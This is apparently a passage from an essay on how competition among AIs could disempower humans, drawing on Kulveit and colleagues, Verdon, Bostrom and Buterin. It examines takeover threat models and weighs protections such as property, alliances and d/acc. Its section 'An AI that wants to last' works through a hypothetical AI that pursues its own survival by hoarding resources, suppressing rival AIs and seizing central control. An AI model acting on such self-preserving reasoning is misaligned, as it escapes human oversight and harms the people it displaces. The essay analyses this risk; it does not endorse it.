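Competition among AIs could also harm people even when every AI does what its owner wants. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies and governments serve people fairly well largely because they need people. Workers have received about 60 percent of US economic output for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of it. A coffee company has to please its customers, who can buy its coffee mainly because they have jobs. If AIs do those jobs, the customers have less to spend and the company has less reason to please them.

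Even if everyone owned a personal AI, as Verdon hopes, competition would still push people to hand their decisions over to it. Suppose one investor approves each decision her AI makes and earns 5 percent a year, while another lets his AI decide everything and earns 8 percent. If they start with the same amount, the second will have about four times as much after 50 years. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms to face the same choice, and expect those that insist on close human oversight to fall behind. People can end up with very little control overall even if each owner has a sensible reason to hand it over.

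At first, people might be richer than ever while AIs direct a growing share of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues call this *relative* disempowerment. In *absolute* disempowerment, people can't meet their basic needs even though the economy is thriving. Suppose a retired woman has an income of $30,000 and spends $12,000 of it on food, rent and electricity. Her income doubles to $60,000, but AI companies bid so much for land and energy that these necessities now cost six times as much, or $72,000. She can't afford them, even if films and medical advice have become much cheaper.

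Governments might not help people. Kulveit and colleagues warn that a state that gets most of its money from taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens, while AI gives it more power to influence them. Companies could also use their wealth to change laws and public opinion in their favor, and all of this could happen without any AI planning a takeover.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose influence. This assumption is reasonable to question, because mass unemployment could lead to strikes, wars or new laws that slow AI down. But people can't rely on such a crisis to keep them safe, and they would find it harder to force a change once factories and armies could run without them.

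### An AI that wants to last

Verdon's advice to anyone who wants to last is to "accelerate or die". But an AI that wanted only its own survival might accelerate for a while and then stop. Suppose it has to choose between three strategies:

| Strategy | Risk of destruction each year | Chance of lasting 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| Stay small and hide | 1 in 10,000 | 37% |
| Keep expanding | 1 in 1,000 | 0.005% |
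| Expand for 100 years, then guard what it has | 1 in 1,000, then 1 in a million | 90% |

With these invented risks, the AI should expand until it has made itself safe and then avoid anything new. It would hoard fuel and spare parts, since energy it used today couldn't repair it in a million years. It might refuse to fund a promising experiment that had a tiny chance of destroying it. Backup copies would also help it survive, but a copy that changed could become a rival. Bostrom mentions that engineers could stop a machine from evolving by encrypting its control system so that almost any random change would make it useless.

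An AI like this would suppress variety in other AIs too, because any new laboratory might build something that could destroy it. It could have good reason to set up the world government that Verdon fears. Verdon warns that anyone who hides in a corner will eventually die because the world keeps changing. This is true of someone who can't control the changes, but an AI that had removed its competitors would have removed much of the change.

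Competition could instead favor agents that care little about their own survival. Suppose a cautious AI lasts forever but never copies itself, while each reckless AI makes two copies of itself every century and half of all reckless AIs are then destroyed. The reckless population grows by half each century, so one reckless AI would have, on average, about 3,300 descendants after 2,000 years. Hanson's colonists are similar, because their way of life survives although nearly all their seeds die. Verdon uses "persistence" for the survival of individuals, ideas and whole civilizations, but these kinds of survival can require opposite behavior.

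AIs with other final goals might hoard too, because of the instrumental convergence that Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, describes.

### What would protect people who can't compete?

People would probably be safer for a while among many competing AIs than with a single AI that pursued only energy. Some of the AIs might care about people, others might seek them as allies, and people would have more time to act. It is less clear that competition would protect someone once AIs could do all of that person's work more cheaply.

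A balance of power would protect people if each strong AI wanted to stop the others from taking human land. Weak countries have sometimes survived between strong ones for this reason. But in the late eighteenth century, Russia, Prussia and Austria kept a balance among themselves by dividing up Poland, which ceased to exist as a state in 1795. People would therefore need at least one strong protector with a lasting reason to refuse a similar deal.

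Bostrom describes how people might stay protected after they had nothing left to offer. If advanced minds can prove that they have permanently committed themselves to an alliance, people could join one and keep its protection. They would have to choose the winning side while their support was still worth something. An alliance that won and kept order permanently would also be a kind of singleton, which accelerationists want to avoid.

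Property would protect people without requiring them to work. If humans owned 1 percent of an economy that had grown 10,000-fold, they would have 100 times as much as the whole economy contains today. AIs that trade with each other might respect human property rights, because stealing from people could make other owners nervous. But slave-owning societies enforced contracts between owners while denying enslaved people the most basic rights. AIs could similarly protect property only for those able to defend it.

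People would also need to own enough to live on before their labor lost its value, and many now own almost nothing. Laws would have to stop AIs from gradually voting or lobbying that wealth away, and food and land prices would have to rise no faster than people's income. Other species can't own anything. A rainforest would survive only if an owner wanted it or a law protected it, and even if a million people loved it, each might leave the others to pay. Bostrom similarly argues that many people may want conscious minds that do things for enjoyment to exist in the distant future, but few may be willing to pay for it.

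Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed defensive acceleration, or d/acc, in 2023. He wants people to speed up technologies that make defense easier than attack, such as secure software and better protection against pandemics, and to avoid giving a small group extreme power over everyone else. Better defenses would partly solve the problem with the 100 laboratories, because a careless one could do less damage. Verdon similarly hopes that better AI will protect people against harmful AI.

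Defense would have to be much cheaper than attack to protect people who had fallen far behind. If one dollar of defense could stop 100 dollars' worth of attack, people with 1 percent of the world's wealth could hold off everyone else. If their share fell to 0.01 percent, one dollar would have to stop about 10,000. They would also need to control the defenses, because a defense system run by AIs they couldn't understand would make them dependent again. Even a perfect defense would only stop attacks, so it wouldn't help the retired woman pay her electricity bill.

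A shared law could limit competition without ending it. Bostrom suggests subsidizing the kinds of mind we value with a tax on the kinds that threaten to crowd them out. He argues that only a singleton could sustain this policy, since a country that adopted it alone would fall behind. But he uses the word broadly enough to include a democratic world government, a stable alliance, or a moral code that everyone helps enforce, and says a singleton could leave most of life unregulated.

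Verdon might accept part of this, since he now favors some balance between central and decentralized control. He wants the central part to be simple, like the US Federal Reserve, which he describes as making one choice for the whole economy. A rule against blocking the sunlight that reaches the Earth would be about as simple, and would leave AIs free to compete for the rest of the Sun's light. But somebody would have to be strong enough to enforce it against the most powerful AI, and people would then need a way to stop the enforcer from becoming the tyrant Verdon fears.
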